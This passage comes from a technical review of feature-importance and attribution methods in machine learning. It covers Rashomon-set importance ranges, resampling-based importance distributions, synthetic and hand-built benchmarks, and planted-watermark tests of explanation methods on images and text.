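For linear models under squared loss, both errors are quadratic functions of the weights, so a computer can find $h$ exactly. With $\gamma = 0$, the minimum in the example comes from the best model that ignores $X_1$, which has an error of 1.0475. Dividing by the largest error allowed, 1.05, gives a lower bound of 0.998. That model is in the Rashomon set and has a ratio of exactly 1, so the range includes 1, the value for no reliance on $X_1$. When the first bound is not tight, a binary search over $\gamma$ improves it, and a similar search finds the upper end. The method also works for penalised linear models and kernel regression, but Fisher and colleagues left neural networks as an open problem.

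If the range includes zero (or 1, for the ratio), at least one good model loses no accuracy when the feature is shuffled, usually because the model doesn't use it. If the reference model is the best possible predictor and a model without the feature is within the tolerance, the feature's unique importance is at most $\varepsilon$. But the feature may still predict the target well. Both ranges in the example include zero, yet dropping both features would raise the error from 1 to 1.95.

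The answer also depends on the tolerance. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the range for $X_1$ shrinks to between 0.17 and 1.01, so every good model relies on it. In their data analysis, Fisher and colleagues set the tolerance at 10 per cent of the loss, which is reasonable but arbitrary.

They also define a conditional version, which uses CFI instead of permutation importance. With the tolerance back at 0.05, this lowers the top of the range for $X_1$ from 1.9 to 0.19, because most of the information a model gets from $X_1$ is also available from $X_2$. The bottom of the range is still about zero.

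Fisher and colleagues applied the unconditional version to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They had no access to the tool, so they used kernel models to predict its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among good models, shuffling race and sex together multiplied the error by 1.00 to 1.56. Shuffling age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by 1.77 to 3.61. So at least one good model could reproduce the scores without relying on race or sex, but none could without relying on the other three features.

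The target here was the output of another model, COMPAS, so the ranges are evidence about COMPAS, not about who reoffends. They apply to COMPAS only if some good model in the class relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does, whether directly or through proxies.

### Reporting only what good models agree on

A range describes one feature at a time, but people often want to know which of two features matters more. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) proposes ranking one feature above another only if that ranking holds in every good model.

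Laberge and colleagues illustrate the idea with 1,000 simulated cases and four features. The first two features have a correlation of 0.75 and play identical roles in the formula for the target. The third also affects the target, and the fourth has no effect. They trained five neural networks on these data, and the networks' errors on test data ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, small compared with the target's standard deviation of 4.91.

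They then computed SHAP values for a case in which all four features had the same value. Four of the five networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$. A model that averaged the five networks gave $x_2$ a score of 4.65 and $x_1$ a score of 3.90, although the two features have the same role in the formula. The fifth network had the second-lowest error of the five, so we can't assume the majority ranking is right. All five networks ranked both $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, and $x_3$ above $x_4$. These shared rankings form a partial order, which leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked relative to each other.

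Laberge and colleagues prove that every statement in the partial order also holds in the rankings that two earlier averaging methods produce. Their method therefore differs from those methods only in leaving out claims on which good models disagree. They suggest that a practitioner could treat two unranked features as equally important, or use background knowledge to choose between them. Treating them as equally important is risky, because with a generous tolerance good models can also disagree about two features that differ greatly in predictive value.

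### Averaging over resampled data

The Rashomon set can change greatly when the data change slightly. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) show this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* with a simulated data set of 124 cases. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from the original cases, with replacement, and found every good sparse decision tree for each sample. The number of good trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. In one sample, the good trees' reliance on the feature $X_2$ ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some of them did not need it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so all of them did.

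Their remedy is to average over the samples. For each bootstrap sample $b$, they calculate the importance $\phi_j$ of feature $j$ in every model in the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}_b$. The Rashomon importance distribution (RID) is the average share of good models in which the importance is at most $k$:

$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_b\!\left[\frac{\bigl|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}\bigr|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}\right].$$

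Each sample counts equally, no matter how many good models it has. The result is a distribution, from which an analyst can take a median or an interval.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes RID as more accurate than other approaches at recovering the important variables in complex data-generating processes. Donnelly and colleagues tested this on four simulations with known formulas. RID separated the features in each formula from the irrelevant ones, but so did four of the simpler methods, three of them based on random forests.

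In a harder test, Donnelly and colleagues generated 500 new data sets from each formula and calculated how much the true function relied on each feature. RID's intervals, which they built from a single training set, contained these values 95 per cent of the time. Each of the other methods missed almost every value for at least one feature. RID was also more stable in the simulations with noise. Its intervals from independent data sets had a median overlap of 0.69, where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.55 for two methods that use the Rashomon set without resampling.

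To connect RID with the data-generating process, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models with losses close to those of the true function also rely on features similarly. They argue that this is realistic for several classes, including linear models. The assumption fails when one feature exactly duplicates another. If the true function uses only $X_1$, a model that uses only its duplicate $X_2$ has the same loss but does not rely on $X_1$ at all. Averaging over more bootstrap samples cannot correct this, because the two columns are identical in every sample. Donnelly and colleagues specify no correlations between features in their four simulations, so the 95 per cent may not hold for data with many overlapping features.

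Gene data often have such overlap. In their main application, Donnelly and colleagues used gene data from 14,614 HIV-infected cells to predict whether a cell had a high viral load. They first kept the 100 variables that best predicted viral load individually. The top result was LINC00486, a gene that no published work had linked to HIV. It had positive importance in 78.4 per cent of good trees, averaged over 738 bootstrap samples. RID also highlighted three genes with known links to HIV.

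The 78.4 per cent is a share of decision trees, not the probability that the gene affects HIV. Donnelly and colleagues also report that the gene's model class reliance overlapped zero in 96.2 per cent of the samples, which they cite as evidence that this older method is too inconclusive to be useful. The two figures are compatible because most good trees use the gene, but in nearly every sample at least one good tree predicts well without it. The gene is therefore a sensible candidate for a laboratory experiment, but the existence of good trees that don't rely on it contradicts their suggestion that LINC00486 is necessary for good models.

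### Estimating attributions without the model

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, estimate attributions for a model they cannot query, such as a company's private credit model. The user supplies only the features of a set of cases and the model's prediction for each. ExplainerPFN is a neural network based on TabPFN, and Fonseca and Stoyanovich trained it on synthetic tasks that they made in three steps:

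1. Draw a random causal graph, generate a table of data from it, and choose some variables as features and one as a binary target.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the target.
3. Calculate that network's SHAP values for every case.

ExplainerPFN learned to predict these SHAP values from the features and the small network's predictions. A correction then makes each case's scores add up to the difference between its prediction and the baseline.

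Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested ExplainerPFN on 11 public data sets by comparing its scores with the actual SHAP values of a random forest. The correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. For comparison, they gave an ordinary TabPFN ten cases with their correct SHAP values and used it to predict the rest. ExplainerPFN, which was given no SHAP values from the forest, did better on four of the 11 data sets. Its scores often matched the order and direction of the effects but not their size, and they became less accurate as the number of features grew.

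Different models can make identical predictions and have different Shapley values, so nobody can recover a particular model's values from its predictions alone. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge this and describe ExplainerPFN's scores as "true to the data". However, ExplainerPFN receives the model's predictions, not the real outcomes, so its scores, like observational Shapley values, can describe the target only as well as the model does. Its training and tests also used the SHAP values of fitted models as the correct answers.

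The scores therefore address a version of the first question, namely which features a typical model with these predictions would have used. This is less than an auditor usually needs. When two features are exact copies, for example, ExplainerPFN cannot identify which one the model uses.

### Does agreement reveal what predicts the target?

Comparing many equally accurate models protects against some accidents of fitting. In Ewald and colleagues' simulation, a very accurate linear model relied on two irrelevant features whose effects cancelled out. An equally accurate model could leave both out, so each feature's range of importance across the models would include zero, which would warn the analyst.

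But all accurate models can rely on the same suppressor. In the two-sensor example, the interference sensor, $X_2$, is unrelated to the brain signal on its own. Any model without it has an error of at least 0.5, so every model with a lower error has to use it. Among linear models with an error of at most 0.05, the permutation importance of $X_2$ ranges from 1.1 to 3.1.

A useful feature can also have little importance in every good model. In the opening example, the noisy copy $X_2$ predicts the target well on its own, but if the tolerance is 0.0001, its permutation importance is at most about 0.002 in every good linear model.

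Agreement among models also depends on which variables the data include. If nobody had recorded $X_1$, every good model would rely on $X_2$, and comparing more models would not reveal that $X_1$ was missing. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) considers unobserved variables together with the Rashomon effect.

Finally, the class of models may be too narrow. In the exclusive-or example, if the class contains only linear models, each coin has a permutation importance of exactly zero in every model, whatever the tolerance.

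Fisher and colleagues tested a less extreme case. They simulated targets with increasingly curved relationships to two features, used only linear models, and checked whether 95 per cent intervals for model class reliance contained the best predictor's reliance. These intervals worked well up to moderate curvature, where intervals based on refitting a single linear model had already begun to fail, but they were roughly two to four times as wide. With stronger curvature, both methods failed, mostly because no good linear model relied on the features to the same degree as the best predictor. Larger samples generally made this worse because they narrowed both methods' intervals around biased estimates.

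## Synthetic benchmarks and what their ground truth is true of

Researchers who simulate data know the formula behind the target, and many use it to grade attribution methods. They train a model on the data, explain its outputs, and compare the attribution scores with each feature's contribution in the formula. But the scores describe the trained model, which may have learned something different from the formula, so researchers can grade an explanation as wrong even when it is faithful to the model.

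Suppose $Y = X_1 + X_2^2$, where the features are independent standard normal variables, and the benchmark trains a linear model. Because $X_2^2$ is uncorrelated with $X_2$, the best linear model is $f(x) = x_1 + 1$. For a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the features' contributions to the formula, measured from their averages, are 1 and $2^2 - 1 = 3$. The model's interventional Shapley values are 1 and 0. These are correct because the model ignores $X_2$, but the benchmark compares them with the formula and records an error of 3 for $X_2$. An attribution method that returned 1 and 3 would get a perfect score, even if it never ran the model.

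A more flexible model would learn the curve, but accuracy doesn't always solve the problem. When one feature duplicates another, even a perfect predictor may use the copy that isn't in the formula.

### Benchmarks that take the answer from the formula

XAI-Bench (2021) and OpenXAI (2022), two collections of tests for attribution methods, both have this weakness. According to Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, XAI-Bench builds its targets by adding up simple transformations of the features and uses Shapley values as the right answers. OpenXAI draws its simulated cases from several normally distributed clusters, each with its own right answer. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *XAI-Units* that a proof supports OpenXAI's answers for the most accurate possible model, but nothing guarantees them for the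 imperfect models that training produces.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish ground truth about the data-generating process from ground truth about the model's behaviour. They criticise XAI-Bench and OpenXAI, among others, for defining the right answer independently of the model.

That criticism is fair when the aim is to test explanations of a model. But when a scientist wants to learn about the data, the right answer should not depend on the model. If the model has learned the wrong relationship, a test of what the scientist can learn from the model should count that as a failure.

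### Models built by hand

XAI-Units uses small neural networks whose weights are set by hand rather than learned through training, so that each network computes a known formula exactly. One network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In others, one feature changes the weight of another or cancels it, or the output is a logical AND or OR of the inputs. Lee, Wong and colleagues usually find a feature's correct attribution by setting the feature to a baseline value, mostly 0, and recording how the output changes. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method reports the effect of removing features from a model whose workings are known.

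For comparison, Lee, Wong and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same data and graded explanations of those networks against the same answers. The table shows the mean squared error of two methods, averaged over five trials. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random feature orders.

| Task | Integrated Gradients, hand-built | Integrated Gradients, trained | Shapley sampling, hand-built | Shapley sampling, trained |
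|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.068 |

On the second task, Integrated Gradients had no error on the hand-built network but an error of 0.084 on the trained ones. Lee, Wong and colleagues expected an increase, because an imperfect trained model may not match the right answers. Some of the 0.084 may arise because the method correctly describes a slightly wrong model, and some may come from a real fault in the method that appears only on trained networks. With only the trained networks, researchers could not distinguish these two causes.

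Hand-built models are also good at exposing software faults. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input, had an error of 62.9 on a hand-built classifier in which some features have no effect. The error came from a misplaced normalisation step in Captum, a popular software library, and fell to zero once the step was corrected. On trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, which was too small to reveal the fault.

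Knowing exactly how a model works doesn't settle what the right scores are. Suppose a feature $x = 3$ would add 3 to the output, but a second feature, $c = 1$, cancels it, so the output is 0. For this task, the ground-truth scores in XAI-Units come from removing $c$ first. The output rises from 0 to 3, so $c$ scores −3. Removing $x$ then lowers it from 3 to 0, so $x$ scores 3. If $x$ were removed first, neither removal would change the output and both scores would be 0. Integrated Gradients gives these zero scores on the hand-built network, where they count as errors. Shapley values also count as errors, because they average over the two orders and give 1.5 for $x$ and −1.5 for $c$.

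When one feature changes another's weight, XAI-Units uses the opposite order and removes the weighted feature first. The errors of Shapley sampling on these two hand-built networks therefore come at least partly from the choice of correct answer, and even exact Shapley values would have errors.

### Right answers from interventions

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also take the right answer from the model, but they allow any trained model, however poor. They alter one part of the input, written $S_j$, and the right answer for that part is the change in the model's output:

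$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

This benchmark tests whether a method can predict what the trained model would do if one thing about the input were different. To keep the altered inputs realistic, it uses data designed so that such inputs also occur normally.

In one experiment, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the outlines of computer-generated birds into sequences of numbers and trained a classifier to recognise 47 kinds of bird. To find the right score for a wing, they removed the wing from the picture, recalculated the outline and ran the classifier again. The classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) was only 0.63. They argue that this doesn't matter because the right answers describe whatever the classifier does, which follows from how they defined those answers. The best method was RISE, which hides random stretches of the input and averages the results.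 Its similarity to the right answers was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Kernel SHAP, which treated every point on the outline as a separate feature, scored 0.007.

The experiment on tabular data had a different winner. It used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label was 1 if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6,$$

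and a neural network learned this rule almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. The intervention was to lower one feature by a single step. Plain gradients scored 0.98 for similarity, well ahead of LORE, a method based on simple rules (0.78), Integrated Gradients (0.64), DeepLIFT (0.64), Kernel SHAP (0.60) and LIME (0.56).

For a step of 0.01, the change in the output is approximately $0.01 \times \partial f/\partial x_j$, so the right answers are nearly proportional to the gradient, and gradients were almost certain to score well. Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide up the difference between an output and a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores can't be relied on to predict the effect of small changes. The results in the table confirm this limit, but they are not evidence that these methods fail at what they were designed to do. In reply to an earlier benchmark,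 Koenen and Wright had already objected that gradients are not suitable right answers for methods that divide up an output.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a model outputs "true" if either of two inputs is true, and both are. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the formula above gives each a score of zero. For this case, XAI-Units divides the change from switching off both inputs equally between them. A method that scores perfectly on one benchmark would therefore fail the other, even though both take their correct answers from the model.

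### Known formulas and well-trained networks

A third approach is to keep the formula as the right answer and try to make sure the model has learned it. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used generated data with 20 features and three classes. Each class's score depended on a few of the features, and the label was the class with the highest score after some noise was added. Only five features mattered in the first two tasks and six in the third. The right answer for each case was the gradient of the winning class's true score, multiplied by each feature's deviation from its mean.

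The networks classified 92, 85 and 84 per cent of the test cases correctly. Katakam graded explanations only for those cases, reasoning that a network may have used other features when it answered wrongly. This is sensible, but correct answers can also come from other features.

There is reason to think that these networks did, because they classified 100 per cent of their training cases correctly, including those whose labels the noise had changed. To do that, they had to learn something that wasn't in the formula, and some of what they learned may have involved the irrelevant features. Katakam takes the perfect training accuracy as evidence that the errors on test data were unavoidable, but it is just as consistent with overfitting.

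This affects the main result. Katakam's method, AGOP-IxG, filters the gradient for each case through the pattern of gradients over the whole training set:

$$e_j = (x_j - \bar x_j)\,(g M_K)_j, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient for the case, $\bar x_j$ is the mean of feature $j$, and $M_K$ keeps only the strongest directions of $M$. The filter removes responses that are unusual for the model as a whole. AGOP-IxG gave the irrelevant features the smallest share of the total importance on all three tasks:

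| Task | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scores | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Curved scores, few features | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Products of features | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

If the networks responded to irrelevant features in some cases, a faithful explanation would include those features, and the filter would hide them. The low shares show that AGOP-IxG is good at finding the features in the formula, but not that it describes the network better than SHAP does. AGOP-IxG also had the highest rank correlation with the right answers on every task, but only narrowly on the second (0.516 against 0.511 for SHAP).

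Katakam also ran ROAR, which removes top-ranked features and retrains the model, on real data about incomes and credit card defaults. All the methods did about equally well, though AGOP-IxG came last on the income data. Katakam says this is because ROAR needs a single ranking for the whole data set, whereas AGOP-IxG is meant for individual cases.

Koenen and Wright's simulations come closer to a network that has learned the formula. Their target is a sum of separate effects,

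$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g(X_1) + \dots + \beta_p g(X_p) + \varepsilon,$$

where the function $g$ is linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, or assigns a value to each category. The features are independent. In one experiment with 12 features, four had a coefficient of 0.1, four had 0.4 and four had 1. For linear effects, the noise limits any model to explaining about 82 per cent of the variance, and the networks explained 81 per cent. They explained less when the effects were not linear.

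Koenen and Wright measured the correlation between each feature's scores and its true effects over 1,000 test cases. This tests whether the scores vary with the feature's contribution across cases, ignoring any constant shift or change of scale. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods had high correlations, especially for strong effects. Plain gradients were no better than random guessing for continuous features. In a linear model, a feature's gradient is the same for every case, so it can't track a contribution that varies.

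In another experiment, only ten of 20 features had any effect, and the task was to pick out those ten. Gradients separated those ten from the rest almost perfectly when the effects were linear or categorical. Methods with a single reference input were much weaker, because even an important feature gets a score near zero when its value is close to the reference.

Koenen and Wright conclude that attribution methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. For example, a feature that contributes 2 when measured from zero may contribute 0 when measured from its mean, and so rank very differently.

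A formula is most reliable as ground truth in simulations like these, which have independent features and no interactions. When features are independent, mixing their values from different cases produces inputs as realistic as the originals, so a network with a small average error will have interventional Shapley values close to those of the formula. A small average error doesn't guarantee that the gradients will be close. If the true function is $x$ and the model has learned $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the mean squared error is only about 0.00005, but the model's slope swings between −9 and 11. With correlated features, the guarantee fails for interventional Shapley values too, because mixing produces unrealistic inputs.

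### A benchmark for what predicts the target

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen test how well an analyst can recover a feature's importance in the population by applying standard methods to different learners. Because they are not grading explanations of a model, they are right to derive the correct answer from the formula that generated the data and to count a learner's mistakes against that learner.

They compare six learners. The simplest is the elastic net, a penalised linear model. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost build boosted trees, which are long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 are tabular foundation models, pretrained networks like the TabPFN that Olsen and Christensen used.

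The 48 scenarios combine two sample sizes (200 or 1,000 cases), two numbers of features (10 or 50), three levels of correlation (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and four types of formula. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen generated 50 data sets for each scenario. In the scenarios with 10 features, the features are:

- a redundant pair, $A$ and $A'$, which affect the target only through their average;
- a feature $B$ that affects the target, and its proxy $Q$, which does not;
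- six irrelevant features, independent of everything else.

With 50 features, there are five redundant pairs, five features with proxies and 30 irrelevant features. The two members of each pair are correlated. The linear formula adds up the effects, and the threshold formula does the same but counts only positive values. The non-linear formula uses functions such as squares and sines, and the interaction formula multiplies effects two at a time. In every scenario, the best possible model explains 80 per cent of the target's variance.

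The right answers are exact because the features are normally distributed. With 10 features, the interaction formula is $\tfrac12(A + A')B$ plus noise, and the predictive value of any set of features is the product of two numbers. When the correlation is 0.9, the first number is 0 if neither $A$ nor $A'$ is known, 0.90 if one is known and 0.95 if both are. The second is 0 if neither $B$ nor $Q$ is known, 0.81 if only $Q$ is known and 1 if $B$ is known. The unique importance is therefore about 0.05 for $A$ and for $A'$, 0.18 for $B$ and 0 for $Q$. All four have zero stand-alone importance.

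The study estimates stand-alone importance with LOCI, unique importance with LOCO and Shapley importance with observational SAGE. For structural importance, it takes the top features from each of the three methods.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen then measure recovery in three ways. The first is an F1 score, which here equals the share of the truly important features that rank in the top $k$, where $k$ is the number of such features. The second is the rank correlation between the estimated and true importances, leaving out the irrelevant features. The third is the error in the features' relative importance.

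### What the learners recovered

LOCO found most of the features the best predictor needs. The average share it found was about 0.94 to 0.99 for the linear and threshold formulas with every learner, and 0.79 to 0.83 for the interaction formula with every learner except the elastic net. LOCI found the needed features well for the three other formulas, but it cannot find them for the interaction formula because none of the needed features predicts the target alone.

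The elastic net did badly when the formula was not roughly linear. Its average share with LOCO was 0.52 for the non-linear formula and 0.37 for the interaction formula. Choosing features at random would have given about 0.35, so LOCO did little better than chance on the interaction formula. A linear model can't represent a product of two independent features with means of zero, so the best it can do is predict a constant. In 262 of the 600 data sets with this formula, every feature's importance was exactly zero. Those scores were correct for the elastic net, which did not depend on any feature, but they revealed nothing about the target.

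The two foundation models did best overall, and their lead was largest for stand-alone importance. With the non-linear formula, they found 94 and 91 per cent of the features with stand-alone importance, compared with 77 to 85 per cent for the boosted trees. For unique importance, they ranked the features better than the boosted trees did with every formula, but found about the same share of them. The two kinds of model differed little on Shapley importance. With the non-linear formula, the rank correlations were 0.80 and 0.81 for the foundation models and 0.79 to 0.82 for the trees.

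Part of TabPFN-3's lead on stand-alone importance probably comes from how the study tuned the boosted trees. It chose their settings once, with all the features available, and kept them when refitting with a single feature, where hundreds of trees can easily overfit. Even with the linear formula, LOCI with XGBoost assigned 60 per cent of the total absolute importance to features that had none, compared with 3 per cent for TabPFN-3. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that separate tuning could change the gap. An analyst who uses LOCI with boosted trees should therefore tune each refitted model.

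In one scenario, LOCO found fewer of the 15 features with unique importance using the foundation models than using the boosted trees. This scenario had the interaction formula, 1,000 cases, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9. LOCO found 67 per cent of these 15 features (about 10) using TabPFN-3 and 57 per cent (about 9) using TabICLv2, but an average of 75 per cent (about 11) using the boosted trees.

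The task was hard for all the learners because ten of the 15 features belong to redundant pairs. By the study's formulas, each of those ten adds only about 1 per cent of the explainable variance once the other features are known. Small differences in accuracy between LOCO's two fitted models can easily hide a contribution of that size. But this doesn't explain why the foundation models did worse than the trees, and nothing in the study explains it either.

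### Better predictions do not always mean better recovery

The foundation models predicted the target more accurately than the boosted trees on all four formulas. If better predictions always led to better recovery, the foundation models would also have found more of the important features. In the table, excess error is the model's error beyond the unavoidable noise, as a share of the target's variance, so a constant guess would score about 0.8. "Found" is the average share of features with unique importance that LOCO identified.

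| Learner | Threshold: excess error | Found | Non-linear: excess error | Found | Interaction: excess error | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| LightGBM | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CatBoost | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
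| Elastic net | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

With the interaction formula, CatBoost had nearly twice the excess error of TabPFN-3 but found as many of the features. With the threshold formula, the elastic net was clearly the worst predictor but found as many features as any other learner. The threshold effect can be written as $\tfrac12(x + |x|)$. A linear model captures the $x$ term and misses the $|x|$ term, which is enough to detect that the feature matters. Errors that LOCO's two models share also cancel.

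The elastic net shows that a good result on one measure can be misleading. With the interaction formula, every feature's stand-alone importance is zero, and the elastic net's estimates were closer to zero than any other learner's. This was because its predictions were almost constant, which would have produced estimates near zero even if the features had been important.

Accuracy still matters when a learner misses a relationship completely, as the elastic net did on the non-linear and interaction formulas. Among learners that capture at least part of the relationship, the differences in the "found" columns are mostly too small to rank them. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen caution that 50 data sets per scenario are too few to settle every small difference.

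### How far the results extend

Heavy computation limited the study's size. It used no data sets with more than 1,000 cases or 50 features, and it tested SAGE only with 10 features. With 200 cases and 50 features, it applied LOCO to only 30 of the features, including ten of the 30 irrelevant ones. It tuned the boosted trees over just ten combinations of settings and averaged four predictions from TabPFN-3 instead of the usual eight. The study therefore compares these particular set-ups, not the best versions of each learner.

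The data are also simpler than most real data. All the features are continuous and normally distributed, and each is correlated with at most one other. In gene data, dozens of features may overlap, and each one's unique importance could be far smaller than in the hardest scenario here.

Finally, the study used two pieces of information that analysts don't have. It gave the methods the number of features to select, so the shares in the table don't measure how well an analyst could decide where to stop. It also gave SAGE the true distribution of the features, which an analyst would have to estimate. With real data, choosing the number of features and estimating their distribution would both add errors that these results leave out.

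## Experiments on images with planted features

Nobody knows the formula that links a photograph's pixels to its label, so several research groups have planted a feature of their own, such as a watermark, in real images or texts. They choose how the feature relates to the label, train a model on the altered data, and check whether attribution scores respond to that relation.

A model may not need the planted feature to classify an image. If the animal in a photograph is enough to identify its class, the model can ignore the watermark, and an attribution method that gives the watermark no importance would be right about the model. Researchers therefore need to know what the watermark predicts and how the model uses it, if at all.

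### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of bedrooms, cornfields and other scenes. Each of the ten kinds of object appeared equally often in each of the ten kinds of scene, so the object carried no information about the scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91 per cent to chance, but raised the scene network's from 94 to 95.5 per cent. Attribution methods should therefore give the object more importance in the object network than in the scene network.

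Among the methods that score pixels, Grad-CAM showed this difference most clearly. Guided backpropagation kept outlining the dog even when the dog hardly mattered. In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed a network's output. In over 80 per cent of images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients still gave the dog much more importance than the scenery it covered. Yang and Kim suspected that some methods did this because they multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, and a visible dog changes the pixel values even when it doesn't change the output.

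They also made the dog informative by adding it to every image of some scenes but not others. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dogs lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network could still have learned to recognise the forest from the background alone. The drop in accuracy doesn't show whether it did, since the training images included no bamboo forests without dogs.

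### Labels that only the planted mark can predict

Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by making the original image useless for predicting the label:

1. They took photographs of two bird species and gave each photograph a new label at random, so that neither the bird nor the background predicted it.
2. They added a mark to every photograph with a positive label.
3. They trained a network on the marked photographs and the new labels.

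The mark is the only thing that predicts the label. A network that ignored it could not expect to be right more than half the time, so a network with 95 per cent accuracy must be using it. An attribution method should therefore put nearly all the importance on the area where the mark can appear. This applies to unmarked photographs too, because a network can treat the absence of a mark as evidence for the negative label.

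Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on images with one of five marks: a text watermark, blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. Seventy of them had test accuracy above 95 per cent. None of the five attribution methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put close to 100 per cent of the importance on the right area. SHAP did best, giving the right area 69 per cent of the importance on average when it covered 40 per cent of the image. Random scores would give it 40 per cent.

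The methods were often better at detecting evidence that was the presence of a watermark than evidence that was the absence of one. SHAP also gave more importance to watermarks in larger type, although analysts most need help finding small ones.

In further runs, the researchers kept each original label with probability $r$ and otherwise flipped it, so the birds became informative again as $r$ rose above one half. Using Shapley's formula to divide up a perfect classifier's accuracy gives the mark a share of at least $1.5 - r$, or 80 per cent when $r = 0.7$. The share that SHAP assigned to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should if the network relied more on the birds. The shares for the other marks showed no such trend.

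Expecting 100 per cent of the importance to fall inside the marked area may be too strict for some marks. A dark centre can mean that the researchers dimmed it or that the whole scene was dark. A network can tell these apart by comparing the centre with its surroundings, which then act as a suppressor, like the interference sensor in the earlier example. Pixels outside the marked area can therefore contribute to high accuracy, although Zhou and colleagues say they cannot, and some of the importance assigned to them may have been correct.

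The practical advice from these experiments is sound. Before explaining a real model, an analyst should train one that has to use a known feature and check that the chosen attribution method highlights that feature.

### Attention and rationales in text

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, so that only these articles predicted the label. The models were over 97 per cent accurate.

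One kind of model had an attention mechanism, which combines the words' internal representations using a weight for each word. People often read these weights as importance scores. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and got 8.6 per cent of the attention, and averaged 10.3 per cent over eleven training runs. In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review predicted the label. These got 12 per cent of the attention, while the uninformative articles in the first half got about 13 per cent.

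A likely reason is that this network mixed information between neighbouring words before it applied attention, so it could get information about an article from the representation of the next word. The attention weights show which positions the network used, but the information at those positions may have come from other words.

Rationale models did much better. One part of such a model selects a few words, and another part predicts the label from those words alone. When all the articles were informative, nearly every model selected them almost perfectly. One model usually selected the first few words of the review instead, though these still included some articles. When only half the articles were informative, the models sometimes missed those and selected uninformative ones, especially the models that learned to select words by reinforcement learning.

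### Gradients that highlight the wrong half of an image

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested plain gradients in two ways. The first, DiffROAR, trains one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then subtracts the second network's accuracy from the first's. For ordinary networks on two collections of photographs, the score was negative when less than 40 per cent of the pixels remained, so the pixels with the largest gradients predicted the class worse than those with the smallest. The score was positive for networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. But like ROAR, DiffROAR retrains the network, so it measures how well the pixels predict the class, not what the original network used.

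Their second test, BlockMNIST, used images made of two blocks, one above the other. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held a square pattern that was the same in every image. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Networks classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

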